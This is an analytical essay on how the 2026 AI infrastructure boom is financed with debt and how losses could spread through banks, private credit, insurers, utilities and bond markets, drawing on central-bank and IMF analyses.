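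The BIS presents this as a risk but doesn't cite a case of it happening. Outright double pledging should be difficult in the United States, where lenders register their claims publicly and check the register before they lend. It is easier to imagine a less obvious version, in which one lender has a claim on the chips, another on the rent from the customer who uses them, and a third on shares in the neocloud that owns them. No asset has been pledged twice, but all three loans depend on the same customer continuing to pay, and lenders couldn't see this from the register.

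### The case for supplier finance

Defenders of these deals can point out that suppliers have long helped customers finance their purchases. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines finance planes. The supplier knows the product and can resell it if the customer defaults.

The comparison works better for a single default than for many at once. When a driver defaults, the carmaker can sell the car to somebody else. If a large AI lab defaulted because demand for AI had fallen short of expectations, other labs would probably be struggling too, and few of them would want its computing capacity. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel faced this problem after the dot-com boom. They had lent young telecoms companies the money to buy their equipment, and when many of those companies failed together, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales.

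A stronger reply is that the data centres are needed anyway. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the supply of capital, power and specialised infrastructure limited the growth of computing more than demand did. If customers are waiting for every chip, others will want the capacity a failed lab leaves behind, so it hardly matters who funded the lab's order.

This was a reasonable description of early 2026, and Anthropic's growth since then supports it. But a shortage can also make demand look larger than it is. As BIS economists point out, companies that fear a shortage sign long contracts to secure future capacity, which can lead to more overinvestment. AI companies also sell some of their products below cost, and OpenAI would presumably sell less if it charged enough to end its losses.

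There were also signs in late 2026 that the shortage was easing. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. At 421,000 GPUs per gigawatt, a fully rented one-gigawatt campus loses about $370 million a year in revenue for every 10-cent drop in the hourly price per GPU. Rents on older chips also drop when better ones arrive, so lower rates don't necessarily mean that demand is falling. Either way, an owner that borrowed expecting its chips to earn a good rent for five years has less income than it planned for repaying the debt.

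The defenders' best argument is that the largest borrowers don't need AI to repay their debts. The five hyperscalers paid nearly $6 billion of interest in the second quarter of 2026, more than double what they paid a year earlier. These IMF figures come from The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), an article on a site whose staff write with AI assistance. The interest is only about 3% of the $197.5 billion a quarter in operating cash flow that the St. Louis Fed's group of data centre builders was earning. If these companies stopped building, about a year of that cash flow would cover the roughly $800 billion of debt that the Federal Reserve found on the balance sheets of a similar group.

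Leases, guarantees and purchase commitments bring the companies' total obligations to nearly $4 trillion, about five years of cash flow. In a slump, the companies wouldn't want all the computing capacity they had promised to pay for.

The hyperscalers' profits also protect only lenders with a claim on those profits. Microsoft's earnings from office software don't help a neocloud's lenders unless Microsoft has guaranteed the loan or still wants to rent the chips. Stan reports that the IMF expects any weak links to be among companies like the neoclouds, which have more debt and lower profits. So the defenders are largely right about the hyperscalers' own bonds, but much less so about loans to the companies the hyperscalers fund.

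### What share prices and credit spreads imply

In the private loans that Aldasoro and colleagues studied in January, AI companies paid a spread of 6.2 percentage points and other borrowers paid 6.1. If lenders expect to lose half of each loan that defaults, a spread of 6.2 points covers their losses as long as no more than 12.4% of loans default each year. For other borrowers, the limit is 12.2%. Lenders expect far fewer defaults than this, because part of the spread is profit and part compensates them for locking up their money. But they apparently thought that AI added at most 0.2 percentage points, the difference between the two limits, to the yearly chance of default.

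The gap stayed insignificant when Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for the size, length and security of the loans and the age and location of the borrowers. Lenders and stock investors were pricing different companies, which helps explain the contrast with AI companies' high share prices. The average AI loan in the data was $169 million, which is very small for a hyperscaler, and a lender to a medium-sized cloud company could reasonably ignore Nvidia's share price.

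The hyperscalers' own bonds are more useful evidence. Their credit spreads widened by about 0.3 percentage points more than those on investment-grade bonds in general between April and October, according to IMF figures that The Culled Criterion reports. IMF staff interpret this as a sign that investors doubt how long the companies' earnings will last. If bondholders expect to lose half their money in a default, the change implies that the companies' annual risk of default rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, since investors also want more interest when a few companies sell so many bonds. An extra 0.3 points on the $305 billion of bonds that the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell this year costs them about $0.9 billion a year, which they can easily afford.

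The interest rate on the junior notes that finance Anthropic's chips more directly reflects the risk that an AI lab won't pay. The rate is 8.5%, 2.75 points higher than on the main senior notes, which Broadcom backs. If the junior holders would lose everything in a default, the extra interest would cover a default risk of up to about 2.75% a year, or roughly one in eight over five years. Investors who accepted that rate thought Anthropic would probably pay, but they were far less sure than buyers of Microsoft's or Alphabet's bonds have to be.

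In June, shareholders were still more optimistic than lenders. BIS economists calculated that the largest companies' share prices implied long-term earnings growth well above what such companies had usually achieved. They noted that some AI companies' credit spreads had begun to widen while share prices still reflected expectations of large gains.

The two markets can price AI's prospects differently, but high share prices help make the debt look safe. A company worth trillions of dollars can sell a few per cent of its shares to repay a loan, and a highly valued lab can raise cash to pay its rent. If AI income disappointed, share prices would fall just as more borrowers needed to raise money by selling shares.

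## How could losses spread through the financial system?

If AI earned less than lenders expect, neoclouds and data centre developers would probably default first. Those defaults alone would hardly threaten a large bank. Falling bond and share prices could do more harm, because they make lenders cautious towards companies that have nothing to do with AI. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis looks unlikely, because the largest borrowers are very profitable and most of their debt is long-term. But banks also lend to the funds and vehicles that hold the riskier debt, and regulators have trouble measuring this indirect exposure.

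Suppose a large AI lab tells its suppliers that it can pay for only half the computing it has ordered. ECB president Lagarde (2026) named some plausible causes in a November letter to two Members of the European Parliament, including competition from a cheaper open-source model and shortages of energy or chips. The suppliers, both hyperscalers and neoclouds, would then have half-built data centres and no customer for part of the space.

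### Bond prices fall before anyone defaults

A bond pays a fixed amount of interest, so its price falls when investors want a higher rate. If the credit spread on a bond paying 5% widens by one percentage point, the price falls by about 7% for a ten-year bond and about 14% for a thirty-year one. If the $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt behaved like ten-year bonds, the same widening would cause paper losses of roughly $80 billion for its holders, even if no borrower had missed a payment.

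Something like this happened to the neocloud CoreWeave in 2026. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes The Economist as reporting that the price of a five-year CoreWeave bond fell by 16% between July and October and its yield rose from 10% to 15%. The price of default insurance implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to service its debts within five years.

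A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a safe government bond pays 4%, CoreWeave's spread is 11 percentage points. Traders usually assume that lenders lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, so the spread covers a default risk of about 18% a year, or a little over 60% in five years. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also want extra return for taking it. But a high interest rate can itself make default more likely. A neocloud that has to borrow at 15% can't profitably buy chips that earn 10%, and it may not be able to refinance its existing loans.

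The Economist wrote that these worries had spread to the stock market, where the Nasdaq had fallen back to its mid-May level. But according to Fan's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds had barely changed and those on high-yield bonds had risen slightly. So CoreWeave, one of the best-known AI borrowers, came under severe pressure without causing a general retreat from lending. That is reassuring, but CoreWeave had not defaulted, and it is a small borrower compared with Meta or Oracle.

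### Vehicles that cannot refinance

In their March box for the BIS, Eren and colleagues gave three examples of how shocks could spread through off-balance-sheet vehicles. A vehicle could have trouble refinancing, private credit funds could become less willing to lend, or lenders could call on guarantees.

A vehicle can default if it has to refinance at a higher interest rate, even when its tenant still pays the rent in full. The hypothetical data centre described earlier owed $8 billion after four years and received $800 million a year in rent. If its notes fell due then and new lenders wanted 6%, interest would be $480 million a year, leaving $320 million to repay the debt. At 9%, interest would be $720 million, leaving $80 million. Above 10%, the rent would no longer cover the interest, and the vehicle would default unless its owners or the tenant put in more money.

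Vehicles with long-term notes don't face this problem for many years. Construction loans are more vulnerable because they usually last only a few years, and lenders expect to be repaid from a longer loan or a securitisation once the building opens. If the lab's announcement scared investors away from new data centre bonds, a bank that had meant to lend for three years would have to hold the loan for longer, leaving it less room to lend to others.

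### Guarantees fall due

A hyperscaler with more computing capacity than it needs may stop renewing its leases. If the buildings have also lost value, its residual value guarantees fall due, and the loss passes from the vehicles' lenders to the hyperscaler. The guarantees protect the insurers and funds that hold the notes as long as the hyperscaler stays financially strong. But if a rating agency downgraded the hyperscaler, it would probably also downgrade the notes of the vehicles that depend on it.

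*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the ECB's November review, examines this problem. It estimates that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The analysis used the companies' own filings (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion in commitments for seven companies. The ECB's sample also includes an eighth, Anthropic, whose commitments of at least $441 billion could explain much of the difference between the two totals. Anthropic owes a large part of that to other companies in the sample, so the group owes outsiders less than the ECB's total.

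In the ECB's bad case, earnings disappoint and the debt behind the build-out "gradually" moves onto the companies' balance sheets, which raises their leverage and weakens their ratings. Much of that debt will move in the good case too, because a tenant has to record a lease once it takes over the building, but by then income will have grown enough to support it. A hyperscaler whose revenue had doubled could record another $100 billion of leases without alarming investors.

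Lichtenberg compares this case to Citigroup in December 2007, when the bank took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to avoid downgrades and forced sales. The vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and when lenders stopped renewing the loans, Citigroup had to act within months. Many of Meta's leases don't begin for years, and its guarantees pay out only after it leaves a site. Meta would therefore have much more time to cut spending or raise money, although investors could mark down its bonds as soon as they expected it to have to pay.

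### What banks could lose

The most detailed public estimate of the banks' risk is *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which three risk specialists at the Chicago Fed published in February 2026. They used loan data that banks with at least $100 billion of assets report to the Federal Reserve. They counted commercial loans to software, energy and semiconductor companies as "AI-adjacent" and compared these loans with the banks' tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses.

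In late 2025 the banks had committed about $450 billion to these industries, and borrowers had drawn about $150 billion of it. The drawn loans averaged 9% of the banks' tier 1 capital, and the full commitments about 25%. The larger figure matters in a crisis because companies running out of cash tend to draw on their credit lines while they still can, so a bank's loans to a borrower are largest just before the borrower defaults.

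| Large banks' commercial loans, late 2025 | Amount committed | Part rated B or below |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $191bn | $50bn |
| Energy and semiconductors | about $275bn | $15bn |

Borrowers rated B or below, a highly speculative grade, accounted for 26% of the software commitments, twice their share of the banks' total commercial lending. Many are unprofitable and depend on investors for new money.

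The specialists described two ways trouble could spread among the industries. Investors might stop funding software companies, which would then spend less on infrastructure, hurting chipmakers, energy companies and data centres. Or AI models might become so efficient that customers needed fewer chips and less power, and lenders would lose money as a result.

The study does not estimate the losses in either case, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the borrowers drew every credit line, a fifth of the money went to companies that defaulted, and the banks recovered half of what those companies owed, the average bank would lose 2.5% of its tier 1 capital. That is less than a large bank usually earns in a year. The study's figure of 25% is a maximum that assumes every borrower defaults and the banks recover nothing.

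The Chicago Fed's measure is too broad because it includes every company in the three industries, even a gas distributor that serves no data centres. It is also too narrow because it leaves out loans to private credit funds and other non-banks, which the specialists couldn't separate out with regulatory data. The 25% also excludes data centre property loans, although the specialists judged that large banks were not heavily concentrated in them.

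The Federal Reserve's later figure of close to $1 trillion does include private credit vehicles, developers and special-purpose vehicles. If the Chicago Fed's averages hold for the banks as a group, that is a little over half of their tier 1 capital of around $1.8 trillion. Under the same assumptions about defaults and recoveries, the banks would lose about 5.5% of that capital. The loss would be serious but far from ruinous, unless losses on other loans came at the same time.

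### How private credit passes losses on

Private credit funds often borrow from banks to increase their returns, and this can turn a loss on AI loans into a shortage of credit elsewhere. Suppose a fund has lent out $15 billion, with $10 billion from investors and $5 billion from a bank. The bank allows it to borrow up to 35% of the value of its loans. If trouble in AI lowers that value by a tenth, to $13.5 billion, the fund's debt rises to 37% of the value, and the fund has to sell about $420 million of loans and repay the bank with the proceeds to get back to 35%.

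If a bank cuts its lending to a fund that holds data centre loans, the fund will sell whatever still fetches a good price, which probably won't be those loans. It may also stop making new loans. A dental chain or parts maker that relied on the fund would then have to borrow elsewhere, even though the bank had lost nothing. If the fund instead drew on its unused credit lines to hold more cash, the bank would have to find that money at short notice. Either way, the bank's caution could spread the shock further than its losses would.

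The danger grows when funds lend to the same companies. The BIS bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* found that a few large business development companies share a pool of borrowers. When one of them marks down a loan to a shared borrower, investors have reason to doubt the others' loans to that borrower. These findings concern loans to software companies, but the same could happen with data centre loans.

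Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, expects such a correction to be quick. Links between institutions could make it "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes", Zhang told the South China Morning Post (Wu 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). That seems right for prices and new lending, which can change in days, but losses on long-term loans would take much longer to appear. The speed of a crisis therefore depends heavily on how many funds owe cash to their banks or investors, because funds that don't can wait.

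### Insurers and pension funds

In May the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit markets. Direct losses at euro area financial institutions were "limited", according to FT Chinese's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Losses grew when the shock spread to other assets, particularly for insurers and pension funds, which would also lose money on shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies.

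The result shows that exposure figures can mislead, because an insurer that owns no AI loans could still lose heavily if frightened investors sold all risky assets. But the simulation covered private credit in general, and the ECB ran it before the heavy borrowing of the summer and autumn. The ECB also warned in May that Europe's financial system could be at risk if its exposure to North American private credit grew, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026).

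Insurers can usually wait for bond prices to recover because they owe most of their money years from now. Waiting is harder if rating agencies downgrade the bonds they hold, since regulators generally require more capital against riskier assets. An insurer short of capital may then sell bonds at a low price. American life insurers have little spare capital. According to Fan, the Federal Reserve found their leverage near its historical high.

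### Falling shares and the wider economy

Lagarde expects an AI shock to reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because European institutions still hold little AI debt. Share prices could fall sharply even if AI did well. Analysts expect earnings per share at the technology companies in the S&P 500 to grow by around 45% a year for the next three to five years, according to the same letter. Over five years, that would multiply earnings more than sixfold. If earnings grew by 20% a year instead, an excellent result by ordinary standards, they would be about 60% lower than expected after five years.

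In its November review, the ECB also warns about the many large companies going public. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB sees such a wave of listings as a possible sign of late-boom exuberance, and that these listings leave markets exposed to an abrupt sell-off.

Households spend less when their shares lose value. If American households cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, a $10 trillion fall in their shareholdings would reduce spending by $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP. Lower share prices would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money. If the hyperscalers halved their projected $800 billion of yearly investment, demand would drop by another 1.25% of GDP, though the countries that make the chips would bear part of the loss.

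Weaker spending would then lower the income of shops, airlines and manufacturers, some of which would struggle to repay loans that had looked safe. Banks would tighten lending further, as in the credit freeze that BIS economists described in June. This is the most plausible way for AI losses to become a general credit problem, since AI loans alone are too small to cause one. It would require a deep and lasting fall in share prices. A sharp drop that reversed within a few weeks would probably have little effect on household spending or construction plans.

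### Does AI borrowing raise costs for others?

Heavy borrowing by hyperscalers can cause what economists call crowding out, even if AI succeeds and everyone gets repaid. Investors have a limited amount to lend, so if hyperscalers want more of it, other companies and governments may have to offer higher interest.

The best evidence, from the euro area, shows little crowding out so far. Lagarde wrote that ECB analysis found only small, temporary effects on the timing and pricing of similar companies' bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. The hyperscalers' own borrowing costs rose in both dollars and euros. Lagarde added that their bonds might help other companies by attracting more investors to the euro market.

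The ECB economists' August warning about European states' borrowing costs appeared in the blog post that Lagarde cites. The economists had measured small effects up to then but worried about what would happen as the bond sales grew. In a speech on 16 November, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, still listed competition with governments for capital among the dangers of the AI boom, according to Colliander's *ECB varnar* (2026).

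The evidence from the United States is less clear. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists told Risk.net that AI companies' bond sales were straining investors' portfolios, partly because the companies give little warning of them. Other companies planning to borrow can't easily prepare for an unannounced $25 billion sale. Yet average investment-grade spreads barely moved while AI borrowers' share of new non-financial bonds rose to about 31%. If AI borrowing were seriously crowding out other American companies, those spreads should have widened.

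*Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that experts also disagree about AI debt's effect on US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Treasury yields rose considerably in 2026, but so did energy prices and inflation, and central banks were raising interest rates. A common rule of thumb is that extra government debt worth 1% of GDP raises long-term rates by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. If AI debt had the same effect, this year's $680 billion would add about 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from the other influences on yields. Another $3 trillion over several years would add 0.2 to 0.3 points, enough for governments and home buyers to notice.

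An AI slump would partly reverse any crowding out. Hyperscalers would sell fewer bonds, and frightened investors would probably buy Treasuries, so governments could borrow more cheaply. Companies with weak credit would gain nothing if their spreads widened by more than Treasury yields fell.

### Comparisons with the dotcom bust and 2008

The ECB wrote that the rapid shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". After the dotcom bubble burst in 2000, shareholders and telecoms lenders lost heavily, but the large banks survived and the American recession was mild. In 2008, by contrast, mortgage losses brought down banks that had financed themselves with loans lasting days or weeks.

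| | Dotcom bust | 2008 crisis | AI build-out in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main borrowers | Telecoms companies, many of them unprofitable | Households, banks and their vehicles | Profitable hyperscalers, plus weaker neoclouds and developers |
| Leverage | High at telecoms companies, low at most internet start-ups | Very high at banks, some with 30 times their equity in assets | Modest at hyperscalers, high in data centre vehicles |
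| Debt maturity | Mostly years | Years for mortgages, often days or months for the banks and vehicles holding them | Mostly more than five years |
| Short-term funding | A minor cause | The main way the panic spread | Bank credit lines to vehicles and funds |
| Bank exposure | Limited | Enough to threaten the largest banks | Close to $1 trillion at the largest US banks |
| Opacity | False accounts at some large companies | Complex mortgage securities | Leases, guarantees and private loans |

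Borrowers' financial strength is the best reason to doubt the comparison with 2008. Many subprime borrowers could repay their mortgages only if house prices kept rising, whereas Microsoft and Alphabet could repay their recorded debts from their existing businesses. Households are financially stronger too. Fan reports that American household debt has kept falling relative to GDP and is below its historical median. Neoclouds and some developers resemble subprime borrowers more closely, because they need new loans or continued growth to repay their existing debt.

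The dotcom boom is a closer comparison. Telecoms companies borrowed to lay cables for traffic that took years to arrive, and the Federal Reserve thinks data centre investment may soon outpace that boom. But fibre laid in 1999 was still useful a decade later, when demand had caught up. AI chips may be outdated in five years, so lenders who hold them as collateral can't wait as long for a recovery.

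Long maturities protect the build-out from a sudden panic because lenders can't demand their money back from a hyperscaler next week, as they did from investment banks in 2008. However, if a ten-year bond paid for chips that last five years, the borrower will have to cover the second half of the loan from another source. Long maturities can therefore leave lenders with larger losses at the end.

Credit ratings deserve more trust than they did in 2008, when agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An agency can judge Meta from more than ten years of published accounts, whereas it had to guess how thousands of mortgages would perform together. Still, investors don't fully trust the ratings. Hyperion's notes were rated A+, well within investment grade, but yielded 6.58%, according to Lichtenberg. Part of that yield compensated investors for the notes' unusual structure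 and the difficulty of selling them, but the ECB found that spreads on hyperscalers' ordinary bonds had also widened relative to other companies'.

The most troubling similarity to 2008 is opacity. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that complex financing could make it harder for investors to see who bears losses, and that off-balance-sheet obligations could magnify those losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). In 2008 banks stopped lending to one another partly because they did not know which other banks held bad mortgages. Doubt about who had guaranteed which data centre could have a similar effect on private credit funds, even if total losses were small.

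Banks are better prepared than they were then. According to Fan, American banks' regulatory capital is close to record levels, although they still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which grow when long-term interest rates rise. The risk of a sudden rush for cash has partly moved to other institutions. Hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's data began in 2013, and lenders can quickly demand much of the borrowed money back.

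Business development companies have limited withdrawals in 2026, which means they don't have to sell loans quickly. But investors who need cash and can't withdraw it from a private credit fund have to sell something else, usually shares or ordinary bonds. Problems in private credit, where loans rarely trade, can spread this way to markets that trade every day.

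## Which risks would remain after share prices had corrected?

A fall in AI share prices would hurt shareholders at once, but borrowers would still owe money on chips that were losing value. Some utilities would have new power plants with too few customers, and pension funds and insurers would still hold thirty-year bonds from a few technology companies.

The abstract of the Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* mentions "long-term structural shifts" but does not list them. The Kansas City Fed adds in its index of recent bulletins that financing the build-out may bring risks to debt markets, so its concern extends to lenders as well as shareholders. Other economists have described several risks of this kind.

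One remaining risk is a long slump in investment. The BIS warned in June that if returns disappoint, the spending surge could turn into "a protracted investment bust", according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Builders and equipment makers that had expanded to serve data centres would then lack orders for years.

Another risk is that the economy stays volatile. The Kansas City Fed paper *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?* says this is possible because the boom is concentrated in volatile industries. The other risks come from the debt and the assets bought with it.

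### Chips that age faster than loans

Companies pay for a rising share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt, as Eren points out, but about two thirds of a campus's cost is computing equipment. In a paper for the ECB's annual forum, Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls AI's physical footprint "long-lived", which is true of the buildings and power lines but much less so of the chips.

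Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan, and the chips lose their value evenly over five years. The table compares repaying the loan evenly over ten years with repaying it evenly over five.

| After | Chips are worth | Owed on a 10-year loan | Owed on a 5-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80m | $72m | $64m |
| 2 years | $60m | $64m | $48m |
| 3 years | $40m | $56m | $32m |
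| 4 years | $20m | $48m | $16m |
| 5 years | nothing | $40m | nothing |

If the company defaults after three years, the ten-year lender is owed $56 million but can sell the chips for $40 million, so it loses $16 million. The five-year lender is owed $32 million and gets all of it back.

If the company doesn't default, the lender loses nothing, but the company still has to pay off $40 million after the chips have stopped earning. If it replaces them with another $100 million of chips and again borrows $80 million for ten years, it will owe $120 million against $100 million of chips. The same will be true each time it replaces them. Every new set has to earn enough to cover its own cost and half of the loan on the old one.

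A shorter loan protects the lender only if the chips hold their value as expected. Used equipment often loses most of its value early. If the chips lost 40% of their remaining value each year, they would be worth $36 million after two years, $12 million less than the balance still owed on even the five-year loan.

Lenders who rely on chips as collateral seem to understand that the chips have a short life. Anthropic's lenders, for example, get most of their money back from five years of rent. The mismatch between the life of the chips and the term of the debt is greater for the hyperscalers' own bonds, some of which run for thirty years. A hyperscaler that bought five-year chips with such a bond would use up six sets before repaying it. Bondholders rely on the whole company's income, so Microsoft could keep doing this for a long time. A company with more debt and less cash, such as Oracle,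 would find it harder.

Brian Judge argues in an article on interest.co.nz that AI's future revenues are uncertain, but borrowers' repayment schedules are fixed. A technology can therefore succeed too late for borrowers to make their repayments. Judge's examples are the American railway boom, which ended in the Panic of 1873, and the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

### How long do AI chips keep earning?

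The companies that own the most chips disagree about how long the chips last. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut its accounting estimate of the life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years in the same month. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits. A company with $100 billion of servers records a yearly cost of $20 billion if it expects them to last five years, and $16.7 billion if it expects six.

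There is some evidence that old chips stay in use. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were in full use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said at about the same time that customers had booked all of its Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, and that a new customer had rented one batch of newer H100s at about 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, and both men were speaking during a shortage, when customers would take almost any chip. The fall in rental rates in late 2026 is a first sign that prices drop when supply catches up.

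But an old chip can stay in use without earning enough to repay a loan. On the earlier figures for a one-gigawatt campus, each GPU accounts for about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At $70 a megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about 17 cents an hour. The owner will keep renting the chip out as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, but needs about $2.47 an hour at first to recover the cost of the campus over five years. If the rent fell to 50 cents an hour, every chip might still be running while the lenders faced heavy losses. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence that the debt is safe, and lenders would learn more from the prices in renewed contracts.

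Scarce electricity can also shorten a chip's useful life. A data centre that can't get more power may replace a working chip with a newer one that does more computing with the same electricity. Chips could therefore lose their value as collateral fastest when demand for AI is strong, though their owners should then have the income to repay their loans.

### Buildings without tenants

Buildings and power plants last much longer than chips, but many serve one tenant or one purpose. Economists call an asset "stranded" if it loses its use long before it wears out.

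Many large data centres have a single tenant, usually a hyperscaler. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler with too much capacity may move its work from leased buildings to those it owns. A modest fall in demand can therefore leave landlords with a lot of empty space. If a hyperscaler uses six gigawatts of its own and four that it rents, and its needs fall by a fifth, it could give up half of the rented space.

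Finding another tenant may be difficult. A building designed for today's racks could need an expensive refit if later chips draw more power or need different cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh also mentions more distant threats, such as AI that runs on phones and in factories instead of in large data centres. But a site with a working grid connection should keep some of its value, because connections are scarce and can take years to get. If other projects fail for lack of power or chips, the finished ones become more valuable.

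Optimists expect the assets to be used even if the companies that built them fail. GARP (2025), a professional association for risk managers, notes that transport companies absorbed the assets of the early railway builders, and that the cables of failed fibre companies became the basis of the telecoms industry. These precedents are a good reason to think that society will get some use from the buildings, but they are less reassuring for lenders. The new owner of a failed project usually buys it cheaply, which is partly why the new owner can make money where the first couldn't.

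Much of the dotcom-era fibre went unused for years, whereas only 1.4% of data centre space was vacant, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in April (Fortune, 2026). But leases can keep vacancy low after demand has weakened, and it is not yet known whether there will be enough demand for the space now under construction.

Investors such as pension funds that bought shares in data centre property trusts as steady infrastructure may also have taken on more risk than they expected. Van Nieuwerburgh found that these shares used to move about half as much as the stock market. In recent years they have moved about as much as the market.

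Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was less worried about stranded assets. In August she said that many AI commitments were still only announcements, according to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Indeed, of the 148 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity announced since 2024, more than three quarters were neither running nor under construction by September. The 20.6 gigawatts under construction would need about $270 billion of buildings and power connections, far less than the trillions projected for 2032. But a company can drop an announcement more easily than a signed contract, and seven large technology companies had already signed over $1 trillion of leases that had not begun.

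### Who pays for unused power plants?

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for the cost of a data-centre campus include substations and grid connections but apparently not power plants, which would be a large extra expense. By his figures, 183 gigawatts of data centres would use as much electricity as about 155 million households, more than there are in the United States.

American utilities normally recover the cost of a new plant from their customers over several decades, at prices that a state regulator approves. If a data centre closes early, the utility's other customers can be left to pay the remaining cost. Suppose a utility builds a $3 billion plant for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over thirty years. The data centre pays for twelve years and then shuts down, with $1.8 billion still to recover. If nobody else needs the electricity and the utility serves a million households,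 each would pay an extra $100 a year for eighteen years, before interest. If the regulator refused to allow this, the utility's shareholders, and perhaps its lenders, would bear the loss.

Regulators can make data centres carry more of the risk. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had signed up for, even if they used less. This helps other customers as long as the data centre's owner stays solvent, but the requirement lasts at most twelve years, and a gas plant can run for thirty or more.

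Power plants are easier to reuse than data centres because homes, factories and electric cars can use the same electricity. The owner of a plant on the public grid in a growing region would probably find other customers, but the owner of an off-grid plant built beside a data centre might not.

### Bonds outlast share prices

A crash in technology shares would reduce the stock market's dependence on a few technology companies. The Kansas City Fed's *Economic Outlook* (2026), a set of slides from July, states that "extreme concentration" in the largest technology companies "creates systemic vulnerability", and charts the ten largest stocks' share of the S&P 500. If those technology companies' share prices halved while others held steady, their weight in the index would fall sharply. But the companies would still owe as much as before, including on their bonds.

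iTiger's *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* puts the US market for investment-grade corporate bonds at roughly $12 trillion. Publicly traded AI debt totals $1.1 trillion. If a little over half of that is investment grade, as it was for the debt issued in 2026, AI accounts for about 5% of the market. If AI companies kept adding $368 billion of such bonds a year, their 2026 pace, and repaid none, while other companies' debt stayed the same, that share would reach about 18% after five years. Most of the market would still be other companies' debt, but a large part of many pensions would depend on demand for computing.

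Whether this is a "structural shift" is debatable. Quartz describes it as more of a reshuffle, in which insurers still buy thirty-year bonds to match their thirty-year obligations, but from technology companies instead of other borrowers. However, three data centre builders are more likely to default together than a railway, a drug company and a water utility.

Long-term borrowing also increases the interest rate risk (duration) that investors have to bear, because long-term bonds lose the most value when rates rise. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Dallas Fed article by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, describes how AI borrowing adds to this risk. The most obvious way is by selling long-term bonds, but private loans can have the same effect. They often charge a floating rate, and a borrower who wants certainty can sign a swap, paying a trading partner a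 fixed rate in return for a floating one. That partner, or whoever it passes the risk to, then loses money when rates rise, much as if it had bought a long-term bond.

Investors may demand higher long-term rates to take on this risk. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has said that hyperscalers' borrowing is already helping to push up Treasury yields (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). The measured effects have been small so far, at least in Europe. A slump would stop most new bond sales, but investors would still bear the interest rate risk on existing bonds until they fell due.

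### "Too big to fail"

In a speech on 4 August 2026, the Kansas City Fed's president, Jeff Schmid, asked whether the AI industry was "becoming another too big to fail". A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to save it. Governments rescued several large banks for this reason in 2008.

Reuters reports that Schmid was concerned about links between borrowers. He described a chain of commitments from a data centre to an energy provider to the community it serves, and asked "is that circle getting too leveraged?" In the power plant example above, the data centre's lenders, the utility and local households all depend on the same tenant. A government might let the lenders lose their money but find it much harder to let a town's electricity bills rise sharply.

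Schmid's remark was a question, and The Next Web rather overstated its significance by calling it "a notable escalation in official tone". The Kansas City Fed's published text of his speech doesn't include the remark, so he probably wasn't announcing a considered position of the bank. In the text, he discusses AI mainly as a cause of inflation, because the build-out has raised the prices of chips, building materials and construction.

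The expectation of a government rescue can do harm even if no rescue comes. Suppose a lender thinks a data centre company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and that it would lose 60% of its money if that happened. The lender needs about 3 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If it believes there is an even chance that the government would repay it, it needs only 1.5 points. On $30 billion of debt, the lower rate saves the company $450 million a year. Projects that weren't worth building at the higher rate now look profitable, and the lender has less reason to check whether the tenant can pay. This effect, which economists call moral hazard, makes a failure both more likely and larger.

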